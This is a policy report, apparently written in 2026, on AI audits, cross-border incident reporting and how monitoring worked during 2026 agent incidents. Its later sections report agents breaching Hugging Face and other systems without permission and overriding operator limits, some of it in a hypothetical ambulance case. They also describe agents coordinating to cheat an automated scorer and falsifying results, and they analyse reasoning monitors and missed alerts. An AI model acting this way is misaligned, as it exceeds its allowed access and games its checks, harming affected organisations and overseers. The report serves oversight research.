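Interviews will reveal little if staff are afraid to speak. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC. An audit agreement can protect employees by stating which topics they may discuss and forbidding retaliation for discussing them.

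### Which audit provisions are binding

The pledges are voluntary, and so is the accord that President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies presented in September. In it, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Reuters found that it did not specify how the companies should conduct the reviews. A company could therefore comply with a short audit by a firm of its choice.

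| Measure | Audit provision | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | No |
| EU AI Act | Independent bodies check some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric ones, before sale | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Bias audits of automated hiring tools | Yes, since July 2023 |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House | Audits of frontier AI companies | No, unless Congress passes it |

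The two binding measures cover particular uses of AI, so a developer could comply with both without letting anyone audit its general-purpose model as a whole.

State legislators have proposed broader arrangements. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models for companies that volunteered. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct, but would not itself have required developers to commission audits. Before relying on either bill, or on the audit provisions of Illinois SB 315, a company should check whether the measure has become law and read the final text to find out who must commission the audit, what access the auditor receives, who sees the full report and what happens after a negative finding.

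### Several auditors or one embedded auditor

An embedded auditor can find faults that outsiders cannot see. The researchers at OpenAI needed internal code and documents to examine its monitoring system, and could not have learned the same things from any number of ordinary queries to a public model. An auditor who stays for months can also follow decisions as staff make them and return to check the repairs.

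But auditors' relationship with a developer can influence what they write. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI's agents over six days, according to Goyal and colleagues. The questions, seven in all, were agreed in advance, and the investigators could not query the main model involved. The two nonprofits stood by their findings, but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, according to Reuters. Auditors who do not need the company's permission would feel less of this pressure.

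Several auditors are also more likely than one to find a fault that outsiders can detect. If each has a 40% chance of finding it and they work independently, three auditors will find it 78% of the time. If all three use the same public tests, the chance stays close to 40%, and if the only evidence is in the training records, it is zero. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, three AAL-1 audits would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, about as much as one AAL-2 audit. The single deeper audit is the better use of the money for checking a claim about the developer's internal practices, but several auditors at different deployers will usually learn more about how different products treat people.

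The developer of a widely used model should have one embedded lead auditor with deep access and several outside auditors with narrower tasks. Deployers or a regulator should choose the outside auditors, so that the developer does not select everyone who checks it. The lead auditor would tell the outside auditors which versions and settings are in use, and they would report failures that may have a common cause in the model. A new lead auditor should take over every few years, although each one will need time to learn how the company works.

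Concerns about trade secrets could make this arrangement harder. According to Reuters, AI companies and evaluators have discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would prevent an embedded auditor from noticing that two developers have the same fault. Outside auditors should therefore be free to work with several developers, with access limited to information that is safe to compare.

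## Coordinating regulators across jurisdictions

Regulators in different countries can share an audit only if they all know there is something to examine. When a model built in one country causes harm in two others, the developer holds most of the evidence, and each government may learn only part of what happened, or nothing.

### One report, three jurisdictions

Suppose ambulance services in Germany and Australia use the same AI agent to assign vehicles to emergency calls. A developer in San Francisco sells the agent and trained the frontier model behind it. In December 2026, after a model update, the agent overrides a limit its operators set and cancels several assignments. One patient in Germany dies, and another in Australia is seriously injured. The developer traces both cases to the update and writes one report.

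In the table, "law" marks steps that a statute requires or permits, "agreement" marks steps that depend on an arrangement between governments, and "goodwill" marks steps that the company or agency could refuse.

| | Who receives the report | Who may pass it on | Who can demand evidence | Who can order a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services (law) | The same office or the Attorney General, to state and federal bodies (law) | The Attorney General, when enforcing SB 53 (law) | A court can fine the developer for failing to report (law), but the developer decides how to fix the agent (goodwill) |
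| US federal government | Super Intelligence Force (goodwill, under political pressure) | The Force, whose reporting process is still in preparation | The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, if existing law covers the case (law) | The same bodies or a court (law); the White House can also apply pressure (goodwill) |
| EU | AI Office (law) | AI Office, to German authorities (law) or to Australia (agreement) | AI Office (law) | AI Office (law) |
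| Australia | Whichever agency the developer contacts (goodwill) | That agency, within its own secrecy rules (law) | Existing regulators if general law applies (law); police, from US firms in serious criminal cases (agreement) | Existing regulators or a court if general law applies (law); otherwise the developer (goodwill) |

#### California and Washington

California's SB 53 covers a loss of control of an AI system that causes death, and does not say that the death has to occur in California. The developer would have 15 days to report the incident, unless it decided that the system had malfunctioned without anyone losing control of it. The Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may forward a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but the list of recipients does not include foreign regulators. The office cannot use SB 53 to order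 a repair. The main sanction is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the Attorney General can seek from a large developer.

The Super Intelligence Force expects immediate reports of such incidents, but its legal power to require them is unclear. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the Force's October statement called disclosure a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Hoefer notes that Emil Michael, the official designing the reporting process, is an under secretary in the Department of War.

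The Force is considering mandatory reporting and has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). If the period began when Trump created the Force on 4 October, it ends on 1 February 2027. The software vendor Emergent reports in *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* that the Force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of firms that report critical incidents. An agency that followed this advice would offer a safe harbour without a statute, so a developer could not be sure that a court or a state attorney general would respect it.

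For now, a federal remedy would have to come from political pressure or existing law. After Anthropic disclosed its agents' visa applications, Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, said it had immediately told the company to help the affected organisations and patch their systems. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, plans to work with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. But legal experts quoted in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* warn that legislators did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind.

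The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It will coordinate the department's AI cases and serve as its main contact point for the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force should reduce duplicate investigations within the department, but it does not create a new offence or a route for foreign requests.

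Kupor also wants the government to check companies' safety claims itself, with outside auditors reporting to company boards, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The companies that signed the White House accord have since promised to hire those auditors by the end of 2026. They want an independent committee to judge whether they are complying and to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports. All of this is still voluntary, and a German or Australian regulator would have no right to see the auditors' findings.

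#### The EU

The EU has the most complete legal route. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer to report the death to the AI Office without undue delay and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article does not expressly limit this duty to harm inside the EU, so a cautious developer would also describe the Australian injury. The AI Office can then request documents, test the model, and require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

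However, the duty applies only if the event meets the definition of a serious incident. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant wiki site in Germany. Company officials knew but chose not to disclose it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), which cites Reuters. OpenAI later said the activity was not a security incident. It has since begun publishing reports on unauthorised behaviour, but says the first six do not cover every case it knows about.

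A second EU reform could simplify reporting when an AI failure is also a cyber or data incident. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU proposed that each member state create a single entry point for reporting cybersecurity and data incidents under several EU laws. The EU's cybersecurity agency would maintain a central information point, and cross-border notifications would be more coordinated, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). This is the Council's negotiating position and not yet law. It would do little for the ambulance case unless the agent's failure exposed data or compromised a computer system.

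#### Australia

Australia has no law that would require the developer to report the injury as an AI incident. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to its parliament that reporting such events is currently voluntary, according to *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. The ambulance service would know something had gone wrong but might not find out about the German death or the model update.

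The Australian government plans to change this after an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare data portal. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and announced an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the regulator would be able to penalise companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks.

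Press reports differ on how firm the reporting duty is. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes mandatory reporting of security breaches. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. The government intends to introduce a bill in 2027.

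Whether that bill covers the ambulance case will depend on its wording. A duty limited to cybersecurity incidents would probably miss it, because the agent did not break into anything. The recommendation is broader and includes "misaligned behaviour". Companies that report promptly may also receive some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

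#### Between governments

The weakest steps are those between governments. California has no duty to tell Germany or Australia. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. If the EU and Australia have not signed one, the AI Office can warn Australia in general terms but may have to leave out the technical details that the ambulance service needs. The quickest way to warn Australia is therefore for the developer to do it directly.

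### Institutes and diplomatic channels

Other public bodies could help explain the failure, but none could order the developer to correct it. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. It has no statutory mandate and tests the models companies choose to submit, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. It can still find things that regulators do not. In July 2026 the institute published an account of nineteen unsanctioned actions that agents took against real systems and people, recorded over ten evaluation runs.

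If the institute had tested the ambulance model, it might know whether the agent tends to override limits. It could publish this or tell other governments, subject to its agreement with the developer, but it could not make the developer restore the earlier version.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects the UK institute with the EU and with similar bodies in other countries, including Australia, Japan, Singapore and the United States. Its members develop methods together and have run joint tests of models. In the ambulance case, they could agree on one test for the faulty behaviour and compare results, so that each country would not have to design its own. But the network is a forum for technical cooperation. It does not receive incident reports from developers on behalf of its members, and it cannot demand a model or a log.

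The United States and China also set up a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, along with a dialogue whose next exchange was due by November. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could help keep one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It would do little for third countries, which gain no right to be told about incidents, and it gives neither government the right to inspect the other's developers.

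### Reporting duties in twenty jurisdictions

Most countries, like Australia, use frontier models but host none of the companies that build them. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, which they call AI middle powers. The group includes the UK, Japan, India, Kenya, Peru and the EU, with France and Germany also counted separately.

Five researchers searched official laws, guidance, strategies and bills between 8 June and 30 July 2026 for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They usually made one record for each section of a document, noting who had the duty, what triggered it and the consequences of ignoring it. They used language models to help extract much of the material, and outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

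The map contains 105 records on serious incident reporting. The paper classes 27 as operative provisions and 78 as confirmed absences, meaning that a completed search found no provision. Ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none at all, while France and Germany rely on EU law.

Most of the 78 absences must refer to individual documents without a reporting duty. Schwab and colleagues describe an absence as a finding about a whole jurisdiction, but twenty jurisdictions could not produce 78 absences on one subject. If a government published ten more guides to AI that did not mention incidents, the share of operative records could fall from 26% to 23% without any change in the law.

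"Operative" is also a generous label, because it includes recommendations, plans and bills that have not passed.

| Feature | Provisions, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Places the duty on the provider of the AI | 9 |
| Binds the provider and is in force | 3, all in EU law |
| Sets a reporting period in hours or days | 6 |
| States no consequence for failing to report | 19 |
| Sets both a period and a consequence | 3 |

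Counting each jurisdiction's reporting provisions hides differences in whom they apply to and whether they are enforced. India and the EU each have five. Three of the EU's bind providers, with fines for failing to report. None of India's applies to providers, and two avoid penalties to encourage candour. Korea has a binding AI law, but its only reporting provision is in voluntary guidance for financial firms.

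The map records what documents require, not what companies or authorities do, so even a more careful count would not measure enforcement. Guidance can have more force than its legal status suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that recipients of ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey". An authority may also have strong legal powers but too few staff to use them. The paper excludes defence and national security, and its incident category does not cover near misses, so it may omit some reporting duties. It is also a draft, and its sample is not representative of all countries.

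Its most relevant finding, which does not depend on the counts, is that every reporting duty in the map requires one organisation to report on something within its own control. None requires an authority to combine reports across developers or compare them across models. In the ambulance case, each government could follow its rules perfectly and still miss the connection between the death and the injury.

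### What a common form can harmonise

A shared form would make that connection easier to find. The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria in eight groups. They cover basic facts such as the date and a description, the type and severity of the harm, the people affected, the economic sector, and the system's data, model and task. Seven criteria are mandatory, and countries can add or leave out others to suit their own laws.

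The developer could enter the facts about the ambulance failure once and send the same core record to California, the AI Office and Australia. If all three used the same harm categories, they could search each other's records without translating between schemes. The form should also include the exact model version and a shared reference number, so that regulators don't count one faulty update as three incidents.

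A common form does not determine whether anyone has to fill it in, nor does it change the three governments' different triggers and deadlines. California might classify the event as a loss of control, the EU as a death, and Australia as a matter for voluntary disclosure, and all three could be correct under local law. The form can record these classifications side by side, but only legislators can make them consistent.

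Officials may also interpret the same word differently. A "serious" injury could mean a hospital stay in one country and permanent disability in another. The form would need worked examples, and officials from different countries would need to classify the same cases regularly to see how often they agree before relying on combined figures.

Finally, having a form does not give authorities permission to share its contents. The form should therefore have a core that every participating authority can see and a restricted annex for logs, personal data and details of vulnerabilities. For the ambulance agent, the core might include the model version and advice to operators to turn off automatic cancellation. Australia could then protect patients while its lawyers worked out whether it could obtain the annex.

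### Why information stays where it is

Secrecy rules protect trade secrets and keep details of weaknesses from attackers, but they can delay useful warnings. Even with a confidentiality arrangement under Article 78, it is uncertain whether the AI Office could use its new powers to help an Australian investigation, because it is allowed to use the information only to enforce the AI Act. Governments could remove much of this doubt by agreeing in advance which facts can always be shared.

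National security makes sharing harder because reports may end up with agencies that normally keep them secret. The head of the Super Intelligence Force is also the US director of national intelligence, and a defence official is designing its reporting process. If officials classified the ambulance report, even other American agencies might not be able to read it. Australia has accepted its review's recommendations but has not published the review, and its prime minister suggested that national security was the reason. Other governments can therefore copy the recommendations without being able to check the findings behind them. It would be easier to warn hospitals or foreign regulators if a civilian agency received reports first and sent a copy to the security services.

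Technical capacity is unequal, and the institutions that have it often lack legal power. Schwab and colleagues found 144 bodies involved in AI governance, 31 of them created specifically for AI. Only four of these 31 had enforcement powers, and one of the four existed only in a Kenyan bill. The EU AI Office was the only body evaluating models that could act on its findings. Information Age reports that the Australian Computer Society raised the capacity problem after the November announcement, asking where the people to test models and investigate incidents would come from.

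A regulator without specialists could ask another country to examine a model, but that country might put its own cases first. The regulator could instead split the cost of a joint team with other regulators. That team would also see more incidents than one serving a single small country, and would become better at recognising them.

Data protection law creates a different conflict, because the developer's logs from Germany contain callers' addresses and symptoms. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign authority's order does not by itself make it lawful to transfer such data, and normally must be based on an international agreement. Australia and the United States have an agreement that lets Australian agencies order data directly from American service providers, but it covers only serious crime. According to HeadTopics, the police opened no investigation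 into the Medicare incident, partly because nobody had formally reported a crime. They might not investigate an ambulance failure caused by a faulty update either.

The investigators may not need the callers' details at first. The model version, the times, the agent's actions and the limit it overrode would probably show whether both services had the same fault. The developer could remove personal data from this material before sending it abroad, and keep the originals in case a court needs them.

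Firms can also choose where to release a product. A developer that dislikes the EU's duties could launch there late or not at all, and a small country may hesitate to impose duties that a large one does not. It is less clear how far the strictest rules spread. Schwab and colleagues discuss an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give thorough documentation only to customers in the EU. However, the EU's code of practice includes safety measures in the model itself, and maintaining a separate model for each market is expensive. The stricter rules are therefore more likely to benefit Australians if the rules require changes to the model rather than only an additional report.

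The government of the developer's home country has more direct influence. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6, and that officials were to approve access one customer at a time. An Australian regulator could not have imposed these restrictions worldwide. Hashim described the arrangement as a licensing regime in practice, although it had no defined standard for a safe release.

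Controlling releases does not stop agents from acting across borders. An agent being tested in California can enter a server in Germany or Australia even if its developer sells nothing in either country. Reporting duties that apply only to products on the local market would miss such a case, so they also need to cover effects on local people and systems.

### The precedent of the International Health Regulations

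The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations already bind nearly every country to a common system for handling dangerous events that cross borders. Each country has a contact point that the WHO can reach at any time. When a country learns of an urgent event, it has 48 hours to assess it, and then 24 hours to notify the WHO if the event meets the criteria.

Officials must always report a few diseases, a rule that Gomez and colleagues adapted for AI. For other events, officials ask four questions: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must report the event if at least two answers are yes.

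Three features would carry over well to AI. OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal went to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, a problem that a permanent contact point would solve. Asking about unusual events and international spread would catch some cases before anyone could prove severe harm. The WHO can also act on unofficial information, such as news reports, and ask the country concerned to verify it within 24 hours. An equivalent body for AI could have asked about the German wiki without waiting for OpenAI to disclose it.

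Compliance with the regulations has been weak, though. Countries had until 2012 to build the basic capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks, but fewer than a quarter said they had met the deadline. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, dozens of countries restricted travel against the WHO's advice. Such restrictions punish countries that report outbreaks and give others a reason to delay reporting. The WHO can publish information and apply diplomatic pressure, but it cannot fine a government. The United States rejected the latest amendments in 2025 and left the organisation in January 2026.

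The incentives to report could be even worse for AI. A country with an outbreak at least has sick people of its own to treat, while the United States would have to report the failures of its leading companies for the benefit of patients elsewhere. The affected country would also lack some of the evidence. A health ministry can test patients on its own territory, but Germany cannot reconstruct the agent's decision from the dead patient's records alone. An AI agreement should therefore require the affected country to report the harm and the developer's home country to obtain the technical facts and pass them on.

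It would also have to reward reporting. Governments could promise not to ban a product solely because its home country had reported a fault, as long as the developer repaired it by an agreed date. The promise would have to be limited, because governments would still need to be able to suspend a dangerous product immediately.

### A network or a central body

In a network, each regulator applies its own law and shares information with the others. A small group could start without a treaty, as Singapore proposed with its reporting pilot. Each member could judge a case by local standards, which is useful where countries disagree about privacy or free speech. If one regulator became too close to developers in its own country, the others could still investigate.

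Twenty regulators would need 190 agreements if each pair negotiated its own. They could avoid this by adopting one common text, but someone would still have to compare the incoming reports. Without such a coordinator, a network can easily repeat the gap in the twenty-jurisdiction map, where many authorities receive reports but none is responsible for assessing them together.

A central body could do this comparison, employ specialists whom most countries could not afford, and send the developer one set of questions instead of three. The News International reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have joined 400 scientists in calling for a global oversight body. But a body with the power to stop a model would need the consent of the countries where the leading developers are based, above all the United States and China. Without that power, it would face the same compliance problem as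 the WHO. A central body would also hold a large collection of sensitive reports.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more limited version, a standards body led by the United States. Many of the leading developers are American, so US authorities can reach their offices, staff and records. In the ambulance case, such a body could probably find the faulty update sooner than Germany or Australia could, and it might also get the update withdrawn everywhere at once.

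The main objection is that people outside the United States would depend on decisions in which their governments had no vote. A standard written in Washington might give more weight to cyberattacks than to ambulance dispatch in Melbourne, and a new president could change its priorities. Chinese developers would have little reason to follow it. Hassabis also runs one of the companies that would have to meet the standards, so other governments have reason to examine who would write and fund them.

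A US-led body would be more useful to other countries if they had defined rights within it. An affected government should be able to file a report, receive the relevant findings and ask for an investigation by a fixed date. It should also remain free to impose stricter rules at home. If the United States rejected these conditions, foreign regulators would still have to obtain the evidence themselves, and they could learn little about local harm from the body's approval of a model.

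For incident reporting, a small central office connected to a network of national regulators looks more realistic than a world regulator or bilateral contacts. National authorities would send the office the common core of each report. Its staff would look for matching model versions and failures across reports, warn the countries concerned and keep a list of contact points. Germany and Australia would keep the power to demand evidence and protect their own patients, while California or the federal government would help obtain records from the developer.

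Such an office could begin with a few countries that already trust each other and have signed a confidentiality agreement. It would need the United States to join before it could count on information from most frontier developers. Until then, members could require developers to notify the office as a condition of selling to their governments. Reporting would remain voluntary for developers that sold nothing to any member government.

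## How monitoring worked in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly entered outside computer systems or contacted public bodies without permission, mostly while being tested. The developer, the affected organisation and sometimes a contractor usually each held part of the evidence. The incidents are therefore a practical test of whether separate organisations can monitor AI together.

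Monitoring can fail at four points. An organisation may fail to detect what an agent has done, trace it to a particular system and company, notify those affected, or learn enough to prevent the next incident. The table gives the main dates and leaves unknown ones blank.

| Event | First detection | Detected by | Notice to those affected | Notice to authorities | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
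| Gemini model breaches an outside system in a test with Irregular, May | | | | | |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission, 26 May | About 26 May | OpenAI | | | August |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, spring | | | | EU, date undisclosed | September, by Reuters |
| Anthropic model files US visa applications, May and August | | Anthropic | | | October |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | | | 10 September | 10 September | |
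| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, 11–13 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July, by OpenAI | Law enforcement by 16 July, by Hugging Face; EU, by OpenAI | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic | Early October | Early October | October |
| Agents target real people and organisations in UK government tests, July | | AI Security Institute | | | Early August |
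| Meta model breaches an outside system in a test with Irregular | | | | | By September |

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation based on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether an agent can exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the evaluation in an isolated environment and turned off its usual filters against hacking to measure the models' maximum capability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models.

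Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since 198 have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Agents that could not solve a task looked for ways to cheat, and some of them found a way to exchange messages.

#### Warnings before the breach

Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. After an internal system failed on 4 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The staff took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and added restrictions. They restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next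 day.

OpenAI had therefore detected the behaviour 46 days before the breach began and connected it to ExploitGym 14 days before, but it did not learn from these findings. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board on 5 and 6 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several signs.

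OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate comes from applying a new tool to a known case, and the outside investigators did not check it. Staff had received earlier alerts and the evaluations had continued, so another alert might have made little difference without a clear instruction to stop. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

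#### What each company could see

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security signals. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after the breach began. By then the agents had run their own code in 41 of the worker processes on its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The breach began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover had been weak.

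Hugging Face described an attack by an autonomous AI system in its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, and said it had informed law enforcement. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was behind them. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight one without restrictions, and did not suggest that the attack could have come from a developer's own test.

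Hugging Face also had trouble analysing the attack because commercial AI models' safety filters blocked its requests when it submitted its records. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. Any organisation that may have to investigate an AI incident should check beforehand that its tools will accept records of an attack.

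OpenAI had the rest of the evidence but did not know it was relevant. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. This alert led OpenAI to investigate, but the flagged activity had played no part in the Hugging Face breach, so the timing was partly luck.

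During that investigation, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the breach. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its own records. These matches showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same event. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, also notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible by asking for the credentials to be revoked.

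OpenAI disclosed its role the next day and wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). This was true of the activity on 19 July, but the later technical report shows that OpenAI needed Hugging Face's records to connect that activity with the breach.

The two companies had in effect compared lists of identifiers by hand. If an agreed channel for this had already existed, Hugging Face could have sent the credentials and account names to AI developers on 16 July, and OpenAI might have recognised them up to four days sooner. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had found the OpenAI server name by then. The name alone would have been weak evidence, because attackers often route traffic through other victims' computers. Faster attribution could not have prevented the breach, which ended on 13 July, but it might have led OpenAI to stop the evaluations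 before agents took over more of its own systems on 19 July.

By 28 July, OpenAI had found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had also used four accounts on four other services. They had used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read information in the other two. OpenAI said it was notifying the services directly but gave no dates.

#### What the outside investigators could examine

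On 26 August, OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a joint 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the terms under which the three investigators worked.

| | Within reach | Out of reach |
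|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the data from 7 July onwards | The warnings in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July |
| Data | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | Direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol | The research model that drove the attack |
| Subject | What the agents did, why, and how they cooperated | Whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repairs were adequate |
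| Publication | The scope and terms of the work, and their findings | Non-public information that OpenAI chose to redact |

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had.

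To check the new set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check is useful to anyone who receives data from the organisation under investigation, because it does not rely on that organisation's word that the data are complete.

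There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although it was one of the two models in the attack. They noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. They did find mistakes, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data.

About 7% of the transcripts also contained results that agents had falsified, apparently in small experiments. The agents did this to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. An investigator therefore also needs an independent record of what happened, such as the one Hugging Face kept.

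Access to the agents' reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face inferred that the agents thought it might host the benchmark's reference solutions. METR and Redwood concluded instead that the agents mostly wanted to know how the scorer worked. Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to a passage reproduced in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian), but it could only infer their purpose.

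The most important gap in the investigation is that the investigators could not examine why OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to verify it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the fuller inquiry that METR recommends. It would establish whether training had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, and could take weeks or months. OpenAI did study its training runs and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks as one run progressed, but that finding rests for now on the company's own analysis.

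#### What California and the EU learned

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local. There was no known death or injury, so the law could have required a report only under its provision on deceptive models. The public broadcaster KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

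That exclusion arguably does not apply, because it covers tests designed to elicit deception, while ExploitGym measures hacking skill. Even without the exclusion, the added risk would have had to be material for the incident to be reportable. A spokesperson for the office said more generally that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation and may be able to ask the questions that METR and Redwood could not.

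OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI gives no date. The law may not have required the notice. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that the AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, and that the reporting duty in Article 55 relates to market access. OpenAI never put the research model on the market, but it does sell GPT-5.6 Sol. A future developer in the same position could decide not to report.

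### Delays in the other cases

The incidents with enough dates to calculate a delay differ in what went wrong.

| Interval | Days | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sees an agent reach the internet (26 May) until the Hugging Face breach begins (11 July) | 46 | Learning |
| Hugging Face cuts off the agents (13 July) until OpenAI identifies them as its own (20 July) | 7 | Attribution |
| False police tip (18 July) until Anthropic notices (28 September) | 72 | Detection |
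| Medicare access (18 June) until the Australian government is told (10 September) | 84 | Detection, notice or both |

The police tip is the clearest example of a failure to detect an incident rather than to report it, since Anthropic told the Philadelphia police within about two weeks of finding the tip. With a contact at each major developer, the police might have traced the tip sooner, but only if they had reason to suspect that an AI model had written it.

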